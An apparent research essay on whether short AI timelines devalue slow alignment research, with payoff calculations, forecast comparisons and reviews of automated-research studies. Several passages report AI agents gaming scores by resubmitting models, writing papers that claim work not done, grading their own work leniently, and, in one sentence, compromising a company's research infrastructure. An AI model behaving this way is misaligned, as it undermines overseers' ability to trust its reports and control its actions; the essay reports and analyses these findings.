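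Fast AI progress affected ARIA's program differently from the way MIRI described. ARIA concluded that someone else would supply part of the work, not that the work would come too late. Chip companies selling to video game players had similarly supplied the graphics processors that neural networks needed. Because ARIA expected others to supply that part, the remaining part, the mathematical tools, became more valuable, and ARIA expanded it.

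Shorter timelines did influence where ARIA wanted to apply the tools. Dalrymple said the program needed to make an impact sooner and that feedback is much faster in information technology. His leading idea was a firewall, mathematically proven to work correctly, that would protect power grids and water systems from internet attacks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* confirms that the applications part of the program later shifted toward cybersecurity as well. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, the tools are meant to help large groups of AI agents produce software and other designs with proofs attached.

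### Judging a program after it stops

None of these decisions shows that the abandoned work would have failed. If MIRI had kept its team for another ten years and nothing useful had come of it, we would have learned something about agent foundations. If the former members produce little now, the theory may be unproductive, or they may have lacked salaries and colleagues. The Dutch grant study could partly separate such explanations because it compared many people with nearly equal scores, but there was only one MIRI team, so no similar comparison is possible.

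Giving up can also help make a pessimistic forecast come true. If several organizations leave an area because progress is slow, progress will slow further, and the next funder will see few researchers and few results.

ARIA's decision will be easier to check than DeepMind's, because ARIA made a forecast about what ordinary AI models would soon be able to do, and researchers can test those models. DeepMind's decision will look premature if Gao or someone else explains a large model completely. If nobody does, that will be weaker evidence that DeepMind was right, especially if few people keep trying.

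MIRI's decisions are the hardest to assess because it kept much of its research secret. A commenter on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025) asked for a list of its recent outputs and budgets, with at least a rough description of any projects too dangerous to publish. Another commenter had asked in 2024 for a postmortem on agent foundations. Researchers who have lost hope in an approach still know which versions they tried and where they got stuck on each. If they wrote this down, a successor with only a few years to work could avoid repeating those attempts.

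## How much of a slow idea's payoff short timelines remove

MIRI parted with its agent foundations team partly because its leaders thought too little time remained, and a funder who agreed might stop paying for slow research altogether. Whether they should depends on when the cut-off date is likely to come and how predictable the idea's delay is. If the median time to the cut-off falls from 24 years to four, an idea that takes about 20 years to mature loses roughly 70% to 95% of its expected payoff, and one that takes about five years loses about half.

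### The calculation

An alignment idea pays off only if it matures before the cut-off date. To find the chance of that, take each delay the idea might have, multiply its probability by the chance that the cut-off has not come by then, and add up the results:

Expected payoff = V × Σ P(D = t) × P(C > t), summed over all possible delays t.

V is the value of the idea if it arrives in time. As before, D is the idea's delay and C is the time to the cut-off. The figures below assume that the idea works eventually, so a funder would have to multiply them by the chance that it does. The formula also treats the delay and the cut-off as unrelated, which would be wrong if AI systems speed up alignment research as the cut-off approaches.

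The simplest assumption is that an unfinished idea has the same chance of maturing every year, and that the cut-off has the same chance of arriving every year. An event with a median wait of m years then happens at a rate of about 0.69/m a year. The chance that the idea comes first is its own rate divided by the sum of the two rates. The 0.69 cancels out, and if d is the median time to the cut-off, we get

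P(D < C) = d / (d + m).

If the median time to the cut-off is four years, an idea with a median delay of five years has a 44% chance of arriving in time, and one with a median delay of 20 years has a 17% chance. If the median time to the cut-off is 24 years, the chances are 83% and 55%. To match the fast idea's expected payoff, the slow idea must therefore be worth 2.7 times as much in the first case and 1.5 times as much in the second. This ratio never exceeds four, the ratio of the two delays, however short timelines get.

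That result may overstate how much of their payoff slow ideas keep, because it assumes that a 20-year idea has a 3.4% chance of being ready within a year of publication. This might be reasonable for something like sparse dictionary learning, which interpretability researchers could use as soon as someone thought of applying it to a language model. It is much less reasonable for an idea that still needs a theory, then an algorithm, and then a test on a large model.

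### Ideas with a predictable delay

Now suppose that the slow idea takes exactly 20 years. The probability that it arrives before the cut-off is 2^(−20/d), which is 3% if d is four years and 56% if d is 24. For an idea that takes exactly five years, the probability is 42% if d is four and 87% if d is 24. With the shorter timeline, the slow idea now has to be worth about 13 times as much as the fast one for the same expected payoff.

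Most slow ideas probably fall in between. Suppose an idea must go through four stages in order, each of which has a constant chance of finishing and takes 5.4 years on average. The median delay is again about 20 years. If d is four, each stage has a 51% chance of finishing before the cut-off, provided the earlier ones did, so the chance that all four finish is 0.51⁴, or about 7%. If d is 24, the chance that all four finish is 56%.

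The shape of the delay hardly matters with long timelines, where all three versions give 55% or 56%, but with short timelines it changes the result by a factor of five. A funder who expects an early cut-off should therefore ask how many steps an idea still needs and whether researchers can work on some of them at the same time, which is much more useful than asking only how long the whole process will take.

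### Current forecasts

The figures of four and 24 years come from forecasts made in the spring of 2026, and the forecasters who made the first have already abandoned it. The four-year figure comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. Its members forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, or about two and four years away.

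In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. This is roughly when a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If the cut-off comes at about the same time, d is close to one year.

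The main reason for the change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on internal data from Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance explained most of the acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that one of Anthropic's co-founders agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Anthropic had removed details from the METR report, which makes METR's work harder to check.

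Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. This is a good reason to expect AI sooner, but when a model misses by that much, we should also trust its next forecast less. The group says it has no firm explanation yet for the miss. The group's simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the full model, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

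Public forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, are later. About 1,800 people have answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). In March 2026, Longterm Wiki recorded their median forecast as September 2032, about six years from now. Most of them made their predictions before METR's report, so the median may have moved since.

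The 24 years come from AI experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, 2050, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which also surveyed people with unusually good forecasting records. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, that the panel answered in April and May and used a demanding definition. Under that definition, AI had to outperform professionals in the top tenth at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

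The long forecast probably deserves less weight than the short ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and the forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. These results make it hard to treat the survey as the safe, neutral choice, but they don't show that 2050 is wrong. People can misjudge the next year's benchmarks and still be right that the last obstacles will take decades.

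#### Why none of these is the cut-off date

None of these forecasters tried to predict the cut-off date, and the events they forecast could come before or after it. The cut-off would come after the Automated Coder if a company automated its programming but let human researchers choose its alignment methods for another year or two. The automation of research is probably closer to the cut-off, because AI systems would then be designing their successors. The cut-off would still come somewhat earlier than that, because methods take time to implement.

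The Metaculus question requires a public announcement of a single system with several abilities. One, according to Manifold's copy of the question, is to pass a two-hour test in which judges use text, images and audio to try to tell the system apart from a person. A developer could have a much more dangerous system that fails one of the criteria, or that it has not announced. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition has a similar problem because it includes a limit on cost, and the most consequential AI systems could easily be in use before AI is affordable for nearly all office work.

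Government intervention or a voluntary slowdown could make the cut-off later than the short forecasts suggest. In August, the AI Futures Project clarified that it forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Several AI companies supported a slowdown in 2026, but it is unclear how much time that will add.

For each forecast, the table shows the chance that an idea arrives in time. A "random" delay means that the idea has the same chance of maturing each year.

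| Median time to cut-off | Random, median 5 years | Random, median 20 years | Exactly 5 years | Exactly 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 17% | 5% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 4 years | 44% | 17% | 42% | 3% |
| 6 years | 55% | 23% | 56% | 10% |
| 24 years | 83% | 55% | 87% | 56% |

If the median time to the cut-off is one year, an idea that takes exactly five years to pay off has a 3% chance of doing so before the cut-off. An idea that takes exactly 20 years has the same chance if the median is four years.

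### The chance of a late cut-off

The figure of 0.0001% shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes that the yearly chance of the cut-off stays the same even after ten years without it. If AI had not automated research by 2036, we would conclude that the problem was harder than it looked and expect a longer wait.

Forecasters give long timelines more probability than a constant yearly chance would. In October 2025, the median on Metaculus was June 2033, with a quarter of the probability before October 2028 and another quarter after June 2045. A constant yearly chance with the same median would put only 16% of the probability more than 20 years away, compared with almost 25% in the forecast. Brendan Halstead's August forecast for the AI Futures Project follows the same pattern. He gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, but a constant yearly chance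 that reached 60% by the first date would reach about 90% by the second.

One person's forecast can also give weight to both short and long timelines. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If we use his dates for the cut-off, an idea that needs exactly 20 years from now to pay off has about a one in four chance of doing so before such AI exists.

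A simple way to allow for a late cut-off is to mix two forecasts. Suppose a funder gives even odds to a forecast with a median cut-off of four years and one with a median of 24. An idea that takes 20 years then has a (3% + 56%)/2 ≈ 30% chance of arriving in time, and about 95% of that chance comes from the long forecast. An idea that takes five years has a 64% chance. To have the same expected payoff, the slow idea must be worth about 2.2 times as much as the fast one, compared with 13 times under the short forecast alone.

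If the funder shortens the first forecast from four years to one, as the AI Futures Project in effect did, the slow idea's chance falls only from 30% to 28%, because it already had little chance under that forecast. The fast idea's chance falls from 64% to 45%, so the slow idea needs to be worth only 1.6 times as much as the fast one. News that very powerful AI may be a year away is therefore worse for five-year projects than for 20-year projects, provided the funder still believes the long forecast could be right.

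For slow research, the weight on the long forecast matters much more than the date of the short one. If the funder lowers that weight from 50% to 10%, the slow idea's chance falls to 8% with a four-year short forecast and to 6% with a one-year forecast. The slow idea then has to be worth 5.5 times as much as the fast one in the four-year case and twice as much in the one-year case. A funder deciding whether to support agent foundations should therefore spend less effort estimating whether AI will automate research in 2027 or 2030, and more estimating how likely it is that the cut-off is still decades away.

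### Whether to start now

It could make sense to delay the research if the cut-off may be decades away. Toby Ord (2014) argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project, that we are "nearsighted" about distant risks. Someone who works on a problem decades ahead may choose the wrong risk or the wrong part of it, or do work that others would have done anyway with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

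Ord also described kinds of work that are better done early. Researchers can correct a wrong course before they have gone far, and those who learn a skill early have longer to use it. Early work can also attract more people, and he thought an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of labor later. He recommended that people concerned about these risks spend the following decade mostly on such preparation and leave most research on specific risks until afterwards.

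The cost of waiting depends on the cut-off. If an idea has a fixed delay, waiting w years divides its chance of arriving in time by 2^(w/d). If the wait makes the research ten times as valuable, it is worthwhile as long as

w < d × log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 × d.

If the median time to the cut-off is 24 years, a funder could wait up to 80 years for a tenfold improvement. The limit falls to about 13 years with a median of four years, and to just over three with a median of one. If the problem takes 25 years to become that much clearer, waiting makes sense only if the median is more than about 7.5 years.

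Ord was writing when surveys of AI researchers gave medians of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI, which left 25 to 35 years. Those timelines made his advice to wait reasonable. If the Metaculus median of about six years is right, waiting is no longer reasonable unless the problem becomes clearer much faster. The decade of preparation he recommended has also passed. Someone who accepted his whole argument in 2014 could now favor direct research after changing only their estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.

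Ord also made an argument that bears more directly on slow ideas, which he called serial depth. Some research consists of steps that have to follow one another, so doubling the number of researchers at the end can't replace an early start. He was least certain about this argument, because the business examples he knew covered a couple of years at most. Backpropagation and mRNA vaccines took much longer, but they only partly support it, since much of their delay came from waiting for other fields. The argument is strongest for work like agent foundations, where most of the missing steps are within the same research.

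Slow research may also have benefits before it matures. Ord accepted that some early research might be needed to show whether a risk is real and to make the subject respectable in universities. A commenter on the essay added that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while people who only talk about research attract people who like to talk. The formula omits these benefits because it gives an unfinished idea a value of zero. They may be the best reason to fund a little slow work under short timelines, though they justify funding good early results more than funding a 20-year plan.

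### Extra weight for short timelines

Some people think funders should give short timelines more weight than their probability alone justifies, because work on them is more neglected. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on the field's problems by then, so a new researcher can still find easier ones unsolved. If AI arrives in 2045, someone else will probably have solved those problems long before.

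This argument depends on diminishing returns, where each additional researcher achieves less than the one before. Readers of Ord's essay disagreed about whether that favors early work. One argued that someone who starts early does a larger share of the total. Another replied that this person solves the easy problems and leaves harder ones for everyone else, so the gain cancels out. That reply fails if the cut-off comes before any later researchers arrive, because nobody else would have solved the easy problems in time.

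To account for neglectedness, suppose an idea that arrives in time is worth three times as much if the short forecast is right. With even odds on the four-year and 24-year forecasts, the 20-year idea must then be worth 3.2 times as much as the five-year idea to match it, up from 2.2. The short forecast would contribute as much as the long one to the slow idea's payoff only if success under it counted 18 times as much. Neglectedness is therefore a good reason to prefer fast ideas, but it adds little to the payoff of a slow one.

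Forethought objects that neglectedness is only part of the comparison. Its researchers consider three scenarios where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the later scenarios, people working on AI safety have more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow to between two and six times their size in the eight years between the first two scenarios.

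The researchers also estimate the value of preventing an AI takeover in each scenario. Preventing one achieves less if a small group then seizes power, or if a war or an engineered pandemic follows. Two of the researchers separately estimated the chances of avoiding four such failures and multiplied those chances together. A future without a takeover was 29% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario by one researcher's estimates, and 54% more valuable by the other's. They thought the 2027 scenario carried a greater risk of extreme concentration of power. In the 2045 scenario, they worried more about the influence of authoritarian governments.

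These numbers are fragile. For the 2027 scenario, one researcher put the chance that people with good enough values would hold power at 57%, and the other put it at 16%. For the 2045 scenario, one researcher's four estimates multiply to about 0.157, but the published total is 0.14. Using 0.157 would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 on that researcher's estimates from 93% to about 75%. Forethought warns that a different scenario could have come out ahead if the researchers had made their estimates on another day.

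Its practical advice is more robust because it depends mostly on what different people can do. Experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, where their labor is scarce and nobody has time to train replacements. Funders should focus on something closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should look further ahead, perhaps to 2045.

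This supports slow research less than a funder might think, because 2035 is only nine years away. An idea that takes exactly 20 years would be ready in 2046, too late for all three of Forethought's scenarios. An idea with a constant yearly chance of maturing and a median delay of 20 years has a 4% chance of being ready by the end of 2027, 27% by the end of 2035 and 48% by the end of 2045. If the 2035 and 2045 scenarios are equally likely, weighting these chances by the estimated value of the future in each scenario makes the two contribute about equally to the idea's payoff.

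Forethought's researchers also expect takeover risk to be lower on long timelines, partly because governments and charities will have had longer to respond. A slow idea would then have less risk left to remove in the scenarios where it arrives in time, so the 56% chance under the long forecast somewhat overstates its value.

### When nothing can work soon

The comparison changes if fast research is hopeless. The forum post *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* considers a researcher who expects AI to cause a catastrophe soon and thinks no available approach can make it less likely. Near-term work would then be useless by assumption. Longer projects would probably not be finished in time either, but they would help if the catastrophe came later than expected. The same reasoning supports recruiting researchers and building up the field.

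The argument is sound, and it holds even if near-term research has some chance of working. If someone gives even odds to two AI timelines, with medians of four and 24 years, a 20-year idea is a better choice than an equally valuable five-year idea when it is more than 2.2 times as likely to work. If the shorter median is one year instead of four, the threshold falls to 1.6 times. So someone who gives the fast idea a 2% chance of working and the slow one a 5% chance should choose the slow one in either case.

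It is much harder to know that fast approaches have such poor chances. The post's author doesn't hold the view the post describes, and thinks nobody could justify confidence in it because people have tried so few near-term approaches. A funder can also learn within a couple of years that a fast project has failed and move the remaining money, but may not know clearly whether a 20-year project is working until after the cut-off.

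Someone who thinks both kinds of research will come too late can also try to delay the cut-off, as MIRI decided to do. Lifland and colleagues also want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. A pause helps fast ideas most. If a pause began now and added five years to the time before the cut-off, an idea that takes exactly five years would be certain to arrive in time. For an idea that takes exactly 20 years, the chance would rise from 3% to 7% if the median time to the cut-off without a pause were four years, and would stay negligible if the median were one year. A campaign for a pause is therefore a weak reason to fund 20-year research, unless the pause is likely to last decades.

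## Handing unfinished research to AI researchers

The calculations so far assume that research continues at human speed until the cut-off date. If AI systems become good researchers before then, people could start work on a slow idea and give it to them to finish, which is known as a handoff. Current AI agents are good at improving a measured score but have mostly failed at open-ended research, and ideas like those in agent foundations need a lot of open-ended research.

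### Nesov's argument

In April 2025, Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that partial progress on a slow idea is worth making even if people have no hope of finishing it before very powerful AI arrives. At some point developers will ask AI systems to do alignment research, and someone will have to tell those systems what to work on. People can give useful instructions only about research they already understand fairly well. If nobody has worked on an idea, people have to rely more on the AI's judgment.

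This argument works even if AI is certain to arrive soon. The earlier formula gave unfinished ideas no value, but Nesov thinks they have some value under short timelines too, especially in agent foundations.

### Who will direct the AI systems

Nikola Jurkovic, commenting on Nesov's post, pointed out that AI agents will finish an idea only if whoever directs them chooses it. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect an idea, the human work on it will probably be wasted. Jurkovic therefore wanted researchers to make their ideas credible and to build the reputations and contacts that would get them hired to supervise AI agents.

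John Wentworth replied that the leaders of AI companies won't matter much, because no company stays far ahead for long, and if even one keeps selling access to a model close to the best, outsiders can direct it themselves. He thought researchers should instead learn how to use AI researchers well.

Lucas Teixeira objected that companies control most of the computing power and would keep more of it for their own research once AI could do research, leaving outside projects too slow to matter. Wentworth doubted that every company would stop selling access, or that computing power would be the main limit on alignment research. Thane Ruthenis thought companies might stop selling their best models once those models became useful for cyberattacks. If AI progress sped up, even a 90-day lag could leave outsiders with much weaker models.

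So far, outsiders have kept their access. In 2026, university researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, on scientific research. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company restricted Astra to more secure environments, even for its own staff, because of its possible cyber capabilities.

The cost may be a bigger obstacle. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. A well-funded nonprofit could afford the median amount for a few people, but a researcher who lives on donations could not.

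### Opportunity cost and trust

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, thought short timelines probably make slow research about ten times less useful. Time spent on theory takes away from work on current AI systems and governance. The theory may also be wrong, in which case giving it to AI systems could entrench bad ideas. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who already do slow research would like to believe it still matters.

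Opportunity cost is the strongest of these objections. Nesov gives a reason to think unfinished work has some value, but he doesn't show that it is worth more than other work. Still, a tenfold loss is smaller than the one in the earlier calculation, where moving the median cut-off from 24 years to four reduced a 20-year idea's chance by a factor of 18. The suspicion of motivated reasoning is a good reason to check the argument, but it isn't evidence of a particular flaw.

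Other commenters doubted that people could trust the AI doing the research. Kabir Kumar thought Nesov was assuming that a very capable AI would not pursue goals of its own. Someone replied that such an AI was possible because current systems did not pursue their own goals. This reply looks weaker now, since OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

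The plan to hand alignment research to AI is circular if people need trustworthy AI to solve alignment and need to solve alignment to get trustworthy AI. One way out is to use AI only for work that people can check. A commenter suggested that researchers should now prioritize ways of verifying an approach, so that they can hand it off with less need for trust.

### The payoff with faster research

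Suppose AI systems do research at ten times human speed during the last year before the cut-off. An idea needs 20 years of research at human speed, and the cut-off is C years away. People work on the idea for C − 1 years, and AI systems then do the equivalent of ten more. The idea is ready in time if

(C − 1) + 10 ≥ 20,

so the cut-off must be at least 11 years away. If the median time to the cut-off is four years, the chance of that is 2^(−11/4) ≈ 15%, compared with 3% at human speed.

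| Speed in the last year | Earliest cut-off that leaves enough time | Chance if the median is 4 years | Chance if the median is 24 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human speed | 20 years | 3% | 56% |
| 5 times | 16 years | 6% | 63% |
| 10 times | 11 years | 15% | 73% |
| 20 times | 1 year | 84% | 97% |

At ten times human speed, AI systems can do only half of the work in the final year, so people must already have done the other half. At 20 times human speed, the AI systems could do all of it, and earlier human work would mainly point them in the right direction. Earlier human work is therefore most valuable if AI researchers are fast, but not fast enough to do all the work in that year.

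Faster research also helps five-year ideas. Such an idea would take only half a year at ten times human speed, so with a four-year median its chance rises from 42% to 92%. The 20-year idea would then have to be worth about six times as much as the five-year idea to have the same expected payoff, down from 13 times at human speed.

The result also depends on how long the fast period lasts. If AI systems reach ten times human speed only six months before the cut-off, the slow idea's chance is 7% instead of 15%. AI that speeds up alignment research will probably speed up the rest of AI research too, which would bring the cut-off forward.

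#### Research that takes a fixed time

Some research takes a long time however quickly the researchers work. One of Nesov's readers gave the example of aging research, where scientists have to follow people or animals for years. In vaccine trials, researchers had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. In alignment, some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for several days, and researchers may need many such runs to measure them. Computing power can also limit how many experiments researchers can run at once.

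If a share q of the work can't go faster, and AI does the rest s times as fast, the overall speed is

1 / [q + (1 − q)/s].

If q is one fifth and s is ten, research goes only 3.6 times as fast, and the slow idea's chance falls from 15% to 5%. This assumes that the slow parts are spread evenly through the project. If researchers did those parts first and left the rest for AI systems, the chance would return to 15%. So people who expect a handoff should start collecting data that takes a long time to gather now. Jurkovic made the related suggestion of putting off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy.

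### Tasks with a clear score

AI agents that do alignment research have had their best results on tasks that a computer can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behavior in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, and tested each one in about 30 minutes on a single processor.

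A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The program took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero. The agents saw the results and tried again. For all ten behaviors, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never been told about.

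For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviors. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the agents had an advantage, because they could test about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

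Another of their experiments is closer to what Nesov proposed. The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. This result may not count against Nesov, because all the agents had also read the survey of earlier human research. When the experimenters removed the survey in a single run on one behavior, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement, down from 29%. On that behavior, 98% of the agents' methods built on an approach people published in 2023.

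Published human research therefore probably guided the agents, and one more idea added little. Agent foundations has a much smaller literature, so additional human work might matter more there. The agents' reliance on published work also somewhat supports Charbel-Raphaël's concern about entrenching bad ideas. The agents switched methods on some other behaviors when an alternative scored better, but they could do so only because they had a score.

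About 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts involved cheating. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Agents can still do worse than people on research that has a clear score. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten agents on research with sparse autoencoders. The best scored 66 overall, compared with 86 for an expert. On the part about steering a model's behavior, the best agent scored 31 and the expert 58.

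### Open-ended research

Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use and access to processors for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference.

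They rejected both papers, scoring one two out of six and the other one out of six. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses were similar to the authors'. But the agents dropped good hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these systems found many of the problems that the human experts later pointed out. The agents responded by adding caveats to the papers instead of changing the research. Both agents stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent, so more money would probably not have helped.

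Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same problems.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test that looks more like a real handoff. Ten scientists described 15 unpublished directions for extending their own papers, mostly in physics, chemistry and quantum computing. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the conditions a successful follow-up had to meet. The agents had no time limit, and the experimenters restarted them up to five times if their work was incomplete.

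Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed an honesty check, usually because the paper didn't match the code, reported numbers that contradicted the records, or claimed work that the agent hadn't done. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 of the runs and found that the agents had judged their own work too leniently in 58. For example, one agent left four experiments off its schedule, then used that schedule to confirm that it had finished everything.

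A paper failed if it missed a single condition, and 128 of the papers lacked some required file or record. That doesn't always mean the science was bad, but 83 also missed the scientific targets. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, so its high marks should be treated with some caution.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) objects that most of the negative results come from older models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, the main model Kirgis and colleagues used, scored 10% on one test of scientific work, while GPT-6 Astra scored 65%. Lee and colleagues also found rapid improvement. Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, and Opus 4.8 passed it on none. However, Astra did not meet all the scientists' conditions for success on any of its papers. The failures are therefore evidence about agents in 2026, and a handoff in 2028 could go much better.

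#### How much help agents need at OpenAI

OpenAI's own figures also show that its agents need help. In September 2026 the company said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities.

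The figure of 3.1 workdays doesn't mean that research went four times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and thinks computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles disappear. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup is also far below the tenfold speedup used in the calculation.

OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028 and says this researcher could also work on alignment. But the company says it can't assume that safety research will keep pace. At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

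### Work that is hard to check

Better agents may not solve the problem if people can't tell whether the agents' research is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is correct, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear standard. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people misjudge systematically.

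Alignment research has many such tasks. Developers can't safely release a powerful AI just to see whether it does something terrible, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how it behaves in tests. Someone then has to judge what the tests show about the real world. The tests may also share a flaw, and ten experiments that all rely on one mistaken assumption provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

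Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those people miss. Many copies of the same model may also make the same mistake. This could happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Choices about which research to pursue are also hard to check, which supports Nesov's point that people shouldn't leave them entirely to AI.

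Agent foundations contains both kinds of work, and proofs are the crisp kind. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and another AI system translated the proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. If Garrabrant and colleagues had written down their definition of good prices but not found an algorithm that satisfies it, an AI system might now be able to find one, and a computer could check the proof that it works.

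But no computer can check whether that definition describes the kind of reasoning that matters for a safe AI. The most useful thing to leave for AI researchers may therefore be precise definitions and unproved theorems, with an explanation of why they matter and what has already failed. The scientists who worked with Lee and colleagues wrote down their goals in that kind of detail, which wasn't enough for the agents of 2026 to succeed but did let the graders see that the papers had failed.

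### Finding overlooked results

AI might also shorten the recognition delay by finding useful ideas in old papers. In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney noticed a problem on a website of Erdős's problems, number 339, that seemed too easy to be unsolved. He asked ChatGPT, which told him where to find a solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11 (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*).

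The papers were hard to find. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies, explains that problem 339 came from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, so checking every paper that cited it would have taken a very long time. A 1984 paper that solved problem 515 proved a more general result in different vocabulary and didn't mention Erdős. Christian Pommerenke solved problem 1043 in 1961, three years after Erdős and two colleagues posed it, but his solution was a brief comment between two theorems, and the main part of the argument was in an earlier paper in German.

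#### How the story went wrong

Sellke wrote on social media that the problems had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder reported his explanation that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

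Some of the criticism overcorrected. Sawhney and Sellke had asked the model to search for existing work, and it gave them references. Weil made the false claim, but Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had copied answers from the internet and presented them as its own. The model also did more than match words, since it had to recognize that a theorem about one kind of function settled a question about another.

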